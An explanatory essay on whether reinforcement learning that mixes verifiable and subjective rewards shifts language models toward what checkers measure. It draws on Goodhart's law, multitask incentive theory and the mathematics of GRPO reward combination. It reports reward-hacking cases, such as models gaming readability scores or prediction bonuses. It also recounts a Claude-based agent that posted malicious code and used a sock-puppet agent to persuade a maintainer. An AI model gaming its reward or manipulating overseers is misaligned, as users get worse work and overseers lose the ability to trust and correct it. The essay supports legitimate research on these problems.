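# Does optimization drift toward the measurable objective when only some rewards are verifiable?

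## Two kinds of reward and the worry about combining them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. Some scores come from a program that checks an answer, while others represent a person's judgement of how good a response is. Developers now train the same model on both kinds of score, which raises the question of whether the model improves mainly at what a program can check, and whether its other qualities get worse as a result.

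### How a score changes a model

During training, a model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes several responses. These differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A scorer gives each response a number, called its reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats with another prompt.

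Suppose a model writes four responses and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, which puts the correct response 0.75 above average and each of the others 0.25 below. These differences, called advantages, set the direction and size of each adjustment to the model. (GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also rescales them within the group.) If all four responses earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. The adjustment applies to the whole response, so a correct answer at the end of a muddled explanation makes the explanation more likely as well as the answer. This effect averages out over many responses only if muddled explanations reach correct answers no more often than clear ones do.

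A maths problem with a known answer allows a verifiable reward. A program checks the response, and the model earns a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A request for advice on turning down a friend's wedding invitation has no answer key, so it needs a subjective reward. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Its predictions then serve as scores. A newer option, described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A judge model checks the criteria one at a time, and a formula combines the results into a single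 score.

The difference between verifiable and subjective rewards is one of degree. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank. A task can have only some of these. For instance, the claims in an essay may be plainly true or false but take longer to check than the essay took to write.

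Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, instead uses information theory to distinguish verifiable tasks from unverifiable ones. For a prompt X and a target output Y, Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling, R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), which is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes. Two gaps can keep R* below 1. More context, such as another medical test, would close the resolvable gap, but not the subjective gap, which exists because the right output depends on the reader's taste. Arithmetic has neither gap, medical diagnosis has a resolvable one, and creative writing has a subjective one that no larger model can remove. Majumdar's account does not always agree with Wei's. Majumdar counts diagnosis as verifiable in principle, but Wei's criteria make it a poor task to train on if the confirming test takes months.

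Even a program's verdict can be wrong. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) notes that a verifiable reward is exact about the conditions its author wrote down, not about what the author intended. There, a program checked whether AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, obeyed written rules. It flagged violations in 71 training runs where the agent had otherwise succeeded, but in 26 of them the rules had wrongly blocked a legitimate action. Checkers can also accept bad work. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found that the official checkers more often accept wrong solutions, while AI-generated checkers mainly reject correct ones. Wrongful acceptance is probably the more dangerous error in training, since it rewards the model for bad work. How much error training can tolerate is an open question, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*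 argues that it can tolerate a good deal.

Some training methods no longer separate the two kinds of reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on fully and partially verifiable tasks in one loop, and treats RLVR as the special case in which a program can check every criterion. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that large-scale training uses programmatic, rubric-based and model-generated rewards.

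### What "drift toward the measurable" could mean

The phrase covers three different claims, and evidence for one may say nothing about the others.

(a) Within a single response, the part that a checker scores improves while the rest gets worse. A model might learn to pass more software tests with code that is hard to maintain. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a small case in which a model rewarded for a correct answer in a required format began giving the answer early, without detailed reasoning. *Right in the Right Way* lists unnatural-sounding responses and a loss of variety among the known failures of RLVR. It adds a second reward from a model that learns to tell human writing from machine output. With that reward, bug fixes came closer to the ones people write and worked just as often, so accuracy did not require the loss of style. However,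 this comparison is with other RLVR-trained models. Showing that the unchecked part got worse would require scoring it separately, on the same prompts, before and after training.

(b) Across tasks, checkable skills improve while others stall or decline. If a model's maths score goes from 40 to 80 while its writing score goes from 60 to 63, writing has fallen behind maths but has still improved. Crowding out is the stronger claim that writing ended up lower than it would have been without the maths training. Only a control run can show that, using a second model with the same amount of training on writing and none on maths. If maths prompts replaced writing prompts in a fixed budget, a lower writing score may just reflect less training on writing.

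Published benchmark scores cannot settle this. Majumdar looked at benchmarks on which the top five models score almost the same, a sign that progress has levelled off. Among these, the best scores are near perfect in maths but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. Majumdar reads this as a sign of the subjective gap, though unreliable grading could produce the same plateau. Another possible explanation for uneven progress is the time and cost of grading. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) observes that human graders and large judge models are slower and more expensive than unit tests, so developers cannot afford to train as heavily on the tasks that need them.

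(c) The score rises while the quality it is meant to measure does not. This can happen with both subjective and verifiable rewards. For subjective rewards, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judge models given a rubric preferred the trained model, while judge models without the rubric preferred the model as it was before training. For verifiable rewards, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, but also that models will produce solutions that pass the check and fail to generalize. Both claims can be true because a compiler correctly checks whether code compiles, which is not what the user wanted to know.

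Evidence for claim (c) has to come from a measurement that was not used in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests dividing the gain on such a measurement by the gain on the training score, and reporting both gains. A ratio near zero means that the model has learned to satisfy its verifier and little else. The survey also recommends measuring the verifier's error rate again on the final model's behaviour. A verifier that agrees with people about ordinary attempts may do much worse on attempts that training has selected for passing it, and every agreement rate in the survey came from ordinary attempts.

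Claim (c) is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes metrics that help improve a system up to a point, past which further optimization is ineffective or harmful. In the first case, true quality levels off while the score keeps climbing, and in the second, true quality falls. The law does not specify where that point lies for a particular reward, and a measure can be useful for a long time before reaching it. The problem is also older than language models. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that gathered reward at the expense of other measures of success.

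### Where the worry comes from

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, made the general argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first part, "You get what you measure", he notes that trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not ways to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. His other examples include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime. He argues that easy-to-measure goals already have an advantage in human institutions, and that machine learning widens it by searching through far more strategies than people could try. He expected people to cope for a while by spotting failures and improving their proxies, until the systems became too complex for human reasoning to correct.

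Christiano's distinction between easy and hard-to-measure goals differs somewhat from the one between verifiable and subjective rewards. He counts persuasion as easy to measure, and a reward model trained on human comparisons measures something close to it, whether people liked the response. By that standard an RLHF score is measurable too, so a model could drift from helping people toward pleasing them even in a training run with no verifiable reward.

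Christiano's more recent warning is much more urgent. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the reasoning that training rewards a model for a high score and not for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then set up a second agent, posing as a user, to talk the human maintainer into accepting it. That is alarming behaviour in pursuit of a task, but it does not show a checkable reward displacing a subjective one, and the speakers called RLHF itself a temporary fix. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes an interview from a few days later in which Christiano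 acknowledged that better graders would help for the next few generations of models.

Wei makes a related prediction and is optimistic about it. "Verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, mainly because fast, clean checks allow many updates, each with a strong signal. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with models far more capable at verifiable tasks than at others. This is the mild form of claim (b), which predicts uneven progress but doesn't imply that writing or advice gets worse. Wei's argument also assumes that the check tracks quality closely. Where it doesn't, the same argument implies that models will quickly get better at passing the check without necessarily improving at the task.

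The opposing expectation is that a model that has learned to plan, keep track of conditions and catch its own mistakes on maths problems should also give better advice. The evidence so far is suggestive at best. *Tulu 3* reports that RLVR improved maths scores while performance on other tasks held steady, which is evidence against harm but not of a benefit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone, so the two can be compatible, at least in that setting.

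*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. When the untrained model gets as many attempts at each problem as the RLVR-trained one, the gap between them often shrinks, which suggests that training mostly teaches a model to pick reliably among solutions it could already produce. If that is the whole effect, the model has less new skill to transfer to other tasks. In other studies, however, long training runs reach solutions that repeated sampling from the original model does not. Instruction following deteriorated in several studies when training rewarded only verifiable endpoints, but in one study RLVR improved it on constraints absent from training. Those constraints are themselves checkable, so even this improvement shows skill transferring from one checkable task to another.

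Clinical researchers have to make the same inference. A trial that measures survival can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. A measurement used this way is called a surrogate endpoint, because it replaces the outcome that matters, which is how patients feel, function or survive. Wei illustrates the underlying difficulty with diets. Anyone can propose a new one in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites thalidomide, which chemists synthesized before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The failure there was in not checking in time rather than in relying on a surrogate, but it shows why a quick measurement is tempting and what it can miss. A drug that shrinks tumours may not help patients live longer or feel better, and similarly,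 a model that scores higher on a test may not be more useful to the people who rely on it.

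## When rewarding one task reduces effort on another

Economists had a theory of how rewarding one task can reduce people's effort on another long before the question arose for language models. Suppose a school pays teachers according to their pupils' scores on a test of basic skills. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which either side can be right, depending on whether effort on the tested skills makes the untested ones harder or easier to teach.

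### Substitutes and complements

In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure, and so pay for, only the first. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, t₁ and t₂, and bears a personal cost that depends on both. The tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of adding effort to the other. For example, a teacher who has drilled arithmetic all afternoon has less energy left for a debate. The tasks are complements if effort on one lowers the cost of adding effort to the other. For example, preparing a grammar lesson may also help the teacher explain how to write an essay.

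For a worked example, let the cost be (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + c·t₁·t₂, where c is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The worker gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of effort on either task, and the employer adds a bonus of a for each unit on task 1. The worker therefore maximizes

t₁ + t₂ + a·t₁ − (t₁² + t₂²)/2 − c·t₁·t₂

Effort on each task rises until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. That happens when 1 + a = t₁ + c·t₂ and 1 = t₂ + c·t₁, which gives

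t₁ = (1 + a − c)/(1 − c²) and t₂ = (1 − c − a·c)/(1 − c²)

| Bonus on task 1 | Substitutes (c = 0.5): t₁, t₂ | Unrelated (c = 0): t₁, t₂ | Complements (c = −0.5): t₁, t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33, 0.33 | 1.5, 1 | 2.67, 2.33 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 3.33, 2.67 |

With substitutes, a bonus of 1 triples effort on the paid task and ends effort on the unpaid one. With complements, the unpaid task gains as well, although nobody pays for it. (Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because c also changes how costly it is to work at all.)

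The result relies on the worker's own motivation. Earlier models usually assumed that nobody works without incentive pay, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some higher-order skills anyway. Without that assumption, the substitutes column would show no effort on task 2 even before the bonus, so the bonus could not reduce it.

In this example, the best bonus for a worker who does not mind risk is B₁ − c·B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2. If c = 0.5 and effort on the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as effort on the measured one, the best bonus is zero, so the employer does best to pay a flat wage even if task 1 is measured perfectly. If the tasks are complements, the best bonus is larger than B₁ because it also increases effort on task 2.

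In the extreme case, an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. Even a small bonus for one task then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this case to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and easy to observe. A builder with such a bonus would neglect courtesy and attention to detail.

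Besides paying a flat wage, an employer can divide the work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested, so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A developer could similarly train separate models, though that doesn't help when one response has to be both correct and well written. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, instead propose hiring someone who cares more than the employer does about the badly measured task, which makes strong incentives on the other task safer. Their model differs from the one above, but the idea applies to both. In the substitutes case, if the worker's own motivation for task 2 is 1.5 instead of 1, a bonus of 1 leaves t₂ at 0.67, the same as for a worker with motivation 1 and no bonus.

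### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that has no motivation of its own for the unmeasured task. The model describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what it allows. The person gives the system a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

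Their first theorem states that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could still raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the room this frees to raise a counted one, so the process would not yet have settled.

The lowest value might still be tolerable, so the second theorem gives conditions that guarantee a bad outcome. First, pushing any attribute far enough must be either impossible or not worth the loss in the others. (Formally, the feasible states that are at least as good as any given level must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough for this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of well-being, however poor, optimizing the proxy leaves the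 person below that level if the omitted attribute's minimum possible value is low enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy counts only the first two. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that their squares can add up to at most 100. The system starts with 3 for each counted attribute and 6.4 for each omitted one, a total of 18.8. Shifting resources toward the counted pair first raises the total to 20, when all four equal 5. The total then falls to 14.1, when the counted attributes reach 7.1 and the others reach zero, even though the proxy rises throughout. The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes can't go below zero, and a developer who stopped when all four were equal would have improved on the starting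 total.

The first theorem's proof assumes that cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for a counted one, which need not be true when the two are complements. In the worked example with c = −0.5, a worker who cared only about t₁ and had a fixed limit on total cost would still set t₂ to half of t₁, because lowering t₂ further would reduce the t₁ achievable within that limit. If clear reasoning helps a model reach correct answers, muddling the reasoning frees no resources for correctness, so the proof no longer holds.

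Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Raising a suitable proxy then always makes the person better off, but the system must protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if each step is small and the system never destroys an omitted attribute unless doing so raises the proxy.

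### Multitask theory applied to AI evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory directly to AI training. They claim to prove that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They start from five axioms, which they intend to be undeniable:

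1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent divides a finite budget of effort among the dimensions.
5. The number of quality dimensions grows with the number of possible pairs of tools that an agent can use.

The main result uses the first four. The agent acts as if it weights each quality by a blend of the evaluation's weight r and the quality's true importance w. A quality covered by the evaluation gets weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. An uncovered quality gets only (1 − λ)w. Uncovered qualities therefore have the lowest weight relative to their importance and receive less effort than under the ideal allocation.

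The fourth axiom assumes both that resources are finite and that every unit of effort goes to one quality or another. The model adds that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. Together, these assumptions make all qualities substitutes from the outset. Wang and Huang acknowledge that reasoning might improve accuracy and coherence at once, and argue that such links, if imperfect, weaken the distortion without removing it. They do not prove this, and one would still need to know how strong the links are.

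A task can receive less effort than is ideal and still improve during training. Suppose a model splits 10 units of effort evenly between accuracy and style, and training then gives it 20 units, of which 13 go to accuracy and 7 to style. If the ideal split is still even, style should get 10 units, so 7 would be underinvestment in the theorem's sense, even though style has improved because it previously got only 5.

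The second axiom is harder to defend for judge models. In Wang and Huang's equations, a quality is uncovered only if it has no effect on the reward, so a single score can cover many qualities. They nevertheless argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the judge is. A score that rose with every quality in proportion to its importance would cause no distortion. Building such a judge may be very hard because the qualities must be weighted correctly, and the number of scores it outputs does not measure that difficulty.

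The fifth axiom supports a separate result about AI agents with many tools. If every pair of tools creates a new way to go wrong, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluation budgets probably won't grow that fast, so the share of dimensions they cover shrinks toward zero. This assumes that a fixed fraction of all pairs still matters as tools are added, and that each dimension has to be evaluated separately, but a test of the final result can catch many bad combinations without listing them. The paper has no experiments, but it makes the testable prediction that the same model with more tools should do worse on qualities that nobody evaluates.

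### What happened when employers paid for one task

In 2004, the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework began linking up to 25% of family doctors' income to quality targets. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) followed 42 activities, 23 of which earned payments, at 148 practices in England. It projected each activity's trend from the three years to 2002–03 and compared the projection with what doctors did. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

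| Activity | First year of payments | Third year of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement, such as recording blood pressure | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing, including flu vaccination | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Neither first-year figure for unpaid activities was statistically significant, so the negative effect appeared only later. Even then, unpaid care did not get worse in absolute terms. Unpaid measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years, but more slowly than the old trend implied. This is crowding out if the old trend would have continued, which is hard to test because the scheme began everywhere at once and left no practices for comparison. Doran and colleagues found that the first two years of data predicted the third well, but that supports a one-year forecast more than a four-year one. The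 share of patients with high blood pressure who had a recorded blood glucose test rose from 25% to 46% in the two years before 2002–03. It reached 78% by 2006–07, below the projected 91%, but growth that fast might have slowed even without the scheme.

The evidence from individual activities is mixed. Flu vaccination of patients with diabetes, which practices were paid for, ended 6.4 points above projection, while the same vaccination for patients with congestive heart disease, which was unpaid, ended 5.2 points below. That looks like substitution between patients, but recording the weight of patients with osteoarthritis, also unpaid, ended 11.6 points above projection, perhaps because practices had got into the habit of recording things. The gains in paid activities may overstate the improvement in care, because five of the six largest were in recording whether patients smoked, which a practice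 can improve by keeping better notes.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The median paid activity was 6.1 points above its earlier trend after one year but only 0.7 points above after three. The median unpaid activity was 1.9 points below trend after three years. This is not independent confirmation, because the unpaid activities all come from one earlier paper and match Doran and colleagues' in number and type. More strikingly, recorded quality fell 10.7 points below expectation within a year after payments stopped. Among 14 activities with data on both changes, the median gain three years after payments began was 1.4 points, while the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9. Doctors may have lost some of their own motivation, or may have stopped recording care they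 still gave. The worked example assumes motivation stays fixed, so it cannot represent the first possibility.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested the theory more directly in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, an experiment with 126 workers at five Chinese manufacturers. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and assembling clock parts. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5% of items and did not record who had made them. Over about three days, every worker had a period with a bonus for output above an hourly target and another with only an encouraging letter. The researchers had every item inspected without the workers' knowledge.

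Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by about 16% and the defect rate by about 72%. Defects were rare, at 0.9% of possible defects before the experiment, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The bonus did crowd out quality, but the factories still got more good work because the extra output outweighed the extra defects.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%, while workers already paid by the piece produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. The published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern. This is probably because piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. By analogy, a model that has already had a lot of RLVR might lose little from more of it, so an experiment that started from such a model could miss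 an earlier loss.

The encouraging letter also raised output by about 9% over the starting level, without a significant change in defects once the analysis accounted for differences between workers. The workers evidently had some effort to spare, so they could put more into one task without putting less into the other.

Other field studies have mostly found weaker trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because employers in those studies could usually see the quality they weren't paying for. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not lower it. Similarly, paying a journal's referees to submit reports on time did not worsen their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya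 and India raised the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones that researchers measured.

### What is scarce when a model trains

The theory applies to a language model only if some resource is limited. That resource could be response length, parameter count, the amount of training or the permitted distance from the starting model.

Response length is the closest equivalent to a worker's time. If a developer caps response length, words used to solve a problem are not available for explaining the answer. But the developer can raise the cap, and the same words can serve both purposes if the model works out the answer by explaining it.

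Parameters store everything a model has learned, so a small model might have to lose some of one skill to gain another. A larger model may have room for both, and skills that rely on the same parameters can help each other. Training is also limited, but this constrains the developer rather than the model, and a control run that includes the same amount of writing training rules it out as the cause of a decline in writing.

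The fourth candidate comes from a limit developers often place on how far training can move the model's output probabilities from those of the starting model. If total movement is capped, any change made for maths leaves less for writing, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint. Often, however, the limit is a penalty subtracted from the reward in proportion to the movement. Moving further on maths prompts does not raise the penalty for a given change on writing prompts, so the penalty alone does not make the two compete. It can even protect writing, as a crude version of holding omitted attributes constant, although it discourages good changes along with bad ones.

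The analogy with a worker fails in other ways. A bonus changes what a worker chooses to do, and the worker in the example would return to the old allocation as soon as the bonus ended. Training changes the model itself, and the change remains when the reward stops. Training also changes how much effort a task takes, because a model that has learned to solve equations needs fewer words to solve the next one. The value of c could therefore shift during training, with two skills helping each other early on and competing later, or the reverse.

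A model also has no obvious equivalent of the teacher's own motivation. Good writing that nobody rewards may persist from earlier training or because it helps produce correct answers, but if it starts to get worse, nothing may restore it. A starting model that already writes well resembles Chaigneau and Sahuguet's well-chosen manager only if that tendency survives training. The theory also has a limited scope. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a forum post co-written by Tom Davidson, argues that the large losses in Christiano's scenario occur outside the relationship between employer and worker, so principal-agent models cannot assess how plausible those losses are.

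The test for competition between tasks does carry over. In the worked example, raising the bonus by one unit changes effort on the unpaid task by −c/(1 − c²) as long as some effort remains, so the direction of the change shows the sign of c. A developer could train several copies of one model with increasing amounts of verifiable reward, keep their training on the subjective reward the same, and have people compare the copies' writing and advice without knowing how they were trained. If writing and advice got worse as the verifiable reward increased, the two kinds of quality would be substitutes under those conditions. If they got better, the two would be complements.

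## How two rewards become one training signal

A training algorithm needs one number for each response, so a developer who scores responses for both correctness and writing has to combine the two scores. The usual method can give one score nearly all the influence, even if the developer values both equally and the model has room to improve at both.

### From two scores to one update

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. A program marks each answer correct (1) or incorrect (0), and a judge model scores how well each is written, from 0 to 1.

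| Response | Correctness | Judge score | Sum | Sum minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.88 |
| D | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

GRPO adds the two scores, subtracts the group's average sum (1.20), and divides by the standard deviation of the group's sums (0.45). The results are the advantages in the last column.

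Response C is the best written, but it is wrong, and the update discourages it almost as strongly as D, which is wrong and less well written. The judge scores have some effect, since B gets a higher advantage than A, and C a higher one than D. But advantages and judge scores have a correlation of −0.62 across the four responses, so overall this update favours worse writing. A developer may be happy to put correctness first, but nobody chose this balance between correctness and writing quality, and another set of responses would produce a different one.

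### Why the reward with more spread has more influence

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, derive where the balance comes from. Write the first reward as r₁ = μ₁ + σ₁z₁. Here μ₁ is its average within the group, σ₁ is its standard deviation within the group, and z₁ is the number of standard deviations by which a response lies above or below the average. With the second reward written the same way, the sum is

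r₁ + r₂ = (μ₁ + μ₂) + σ₁z₁ + σ₂z₂

Subtracting the group average removes the bracket. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum, σ, then gives

advantage = (σ₁z₁ + σ₂z₂)/σ

Each reward therefore counts in proportion to its standard deviation σ within the group. In the example, σ is 0.5 for correctness and 0.07 for the judge score, so correctness has about seven times the weight. If the developer multiplies the rewards by weights w₁ and w₂, the real weights become w₁σ₁ and w₂σ₂. Multiplying the judge score by seven would balance the two rewards here, but standard deviations differ between prompts and change during training, so no fixed multiplier keeps the rewards balanced.

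A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that score 1. This is 0.5 when half the responses are correct, 0.3 when 90% are, and zero when all are, so correctness counts most on problems that the model solves about half the time. If a judge scores most responses between 0.6 and 0.8, its scores vary less than correctness does on those problems, which is one way for optimization to drift toward the verifiable reward. The drift comes from the difference in spread, not from checkability. If the judge used a scale from 0 to 10, the same formula for combining the rewards could favour writing over correctness.

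In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of imbalance in English-to-Japanese translation. They rewarded small models for accuracy and readability, and the readability score consistently varied more. After GRPO training, a Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model earned a nearly perfect readability score by leaving the text in English. A judge model that considered both qualities preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. The other two models also gained readability and lost accuracy, but the judge preferred them to their original versions 66% and 53% of the time.

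### When every response is right, or every one is wrong

If all the responses to a prompt are correct, correctness doesn't affect their advantages, and the judge's scores for writing alone determine the update, however little they differ. For example, if four correct responses have judge scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. It would give the same advantages if the first response were correct, the other three were wrong, and all four had equal judge scores.

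Lowering the weight on the judge score doesn't help here. The weight multiplies both the differences between the scores and the standard deviation they are divided by, so it cancels out.

Such groups become common as a model improves. If it solves a problem with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all get the same mark is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, that is less than 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. Successful training on a verifiable reward can therefore hand more and more of the updates to the judge, which is the opposite of drift toward the measurable. (Some developers filter these groups out, which prevents it.)

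*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) treats this as an advantage of having a second reward, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from a group with identical correctness scores. The benefit depends on what the second reward encourages. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified it. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

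Wang tried bonus weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and success ended at 1% or below each time, as the cancellation implies. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents trained without the bonus. A program checked both the predictions and the tasks, so here one verifiable reward displaced another.

With a subjective reward, the division can also magnify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each score as true quality plus a random error. If the responses are about equally good, most of the differences between their scores are errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives those errors as much influence as real differences in quality would have. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when training used a reward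 model's scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar problem in image generation, where reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images. It calls the result an "illusory advantage" because training then amplifies differences that may not reflect quality.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates how large the effect can be. With eight responses, at least one right and one wrong, the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it scales one group at most 1.51 times as much as another. If the reward is instead an average of votes from 40 people, the division can magnify one person's vote 40 times in the worst case. Training on such averages broke down for one model, but another trained normally once the researchers had controlled the length of its responses.

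### Standardizing each reward first

A simple remedy for unequal spread is to standardize each reward separately and add the results. Ichihara and colleagues did this in their translation experiment, and the judge then preferred the trained Llama model to the original 69% of the time. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step and then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

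In the worked example, the standardized correctness scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the standardized judge scores are −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. Their sums are:

| Response | Add first, then standardize | Standardize first, then add |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct, worst written) | 0.88 | −0.41 |
| B (correct) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| C (wrong, best written) | −0.88 | 0.41 |
| D (wrong) | −1.10 | −1.00 |

The two rewards now have equal weight, but the update encourages a wrong answer and discourages a correct one. The developer can fix this by giving correctness a weight of 2, which changes the advantages to 0.59, 2, −0.59 and −2. The weights are easier to interpret under this method because the spread of the scores no longer alters their effect.

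Small differences in the judge's scores always count in full. The gap of 0.20 between A and C counts the same whether it reflects much better writing or is mostly noise. Equal weighting is therefore a poor default if the judge is much less reliable than the program.

Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO for a different reason. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes/no rewards, and the first response earns neither. GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both as for earning one. GDPO still loses some distinctions. If two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, Liu and colleagues expect nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the standardized rewards are exact opposites, so every advantage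 is zero.

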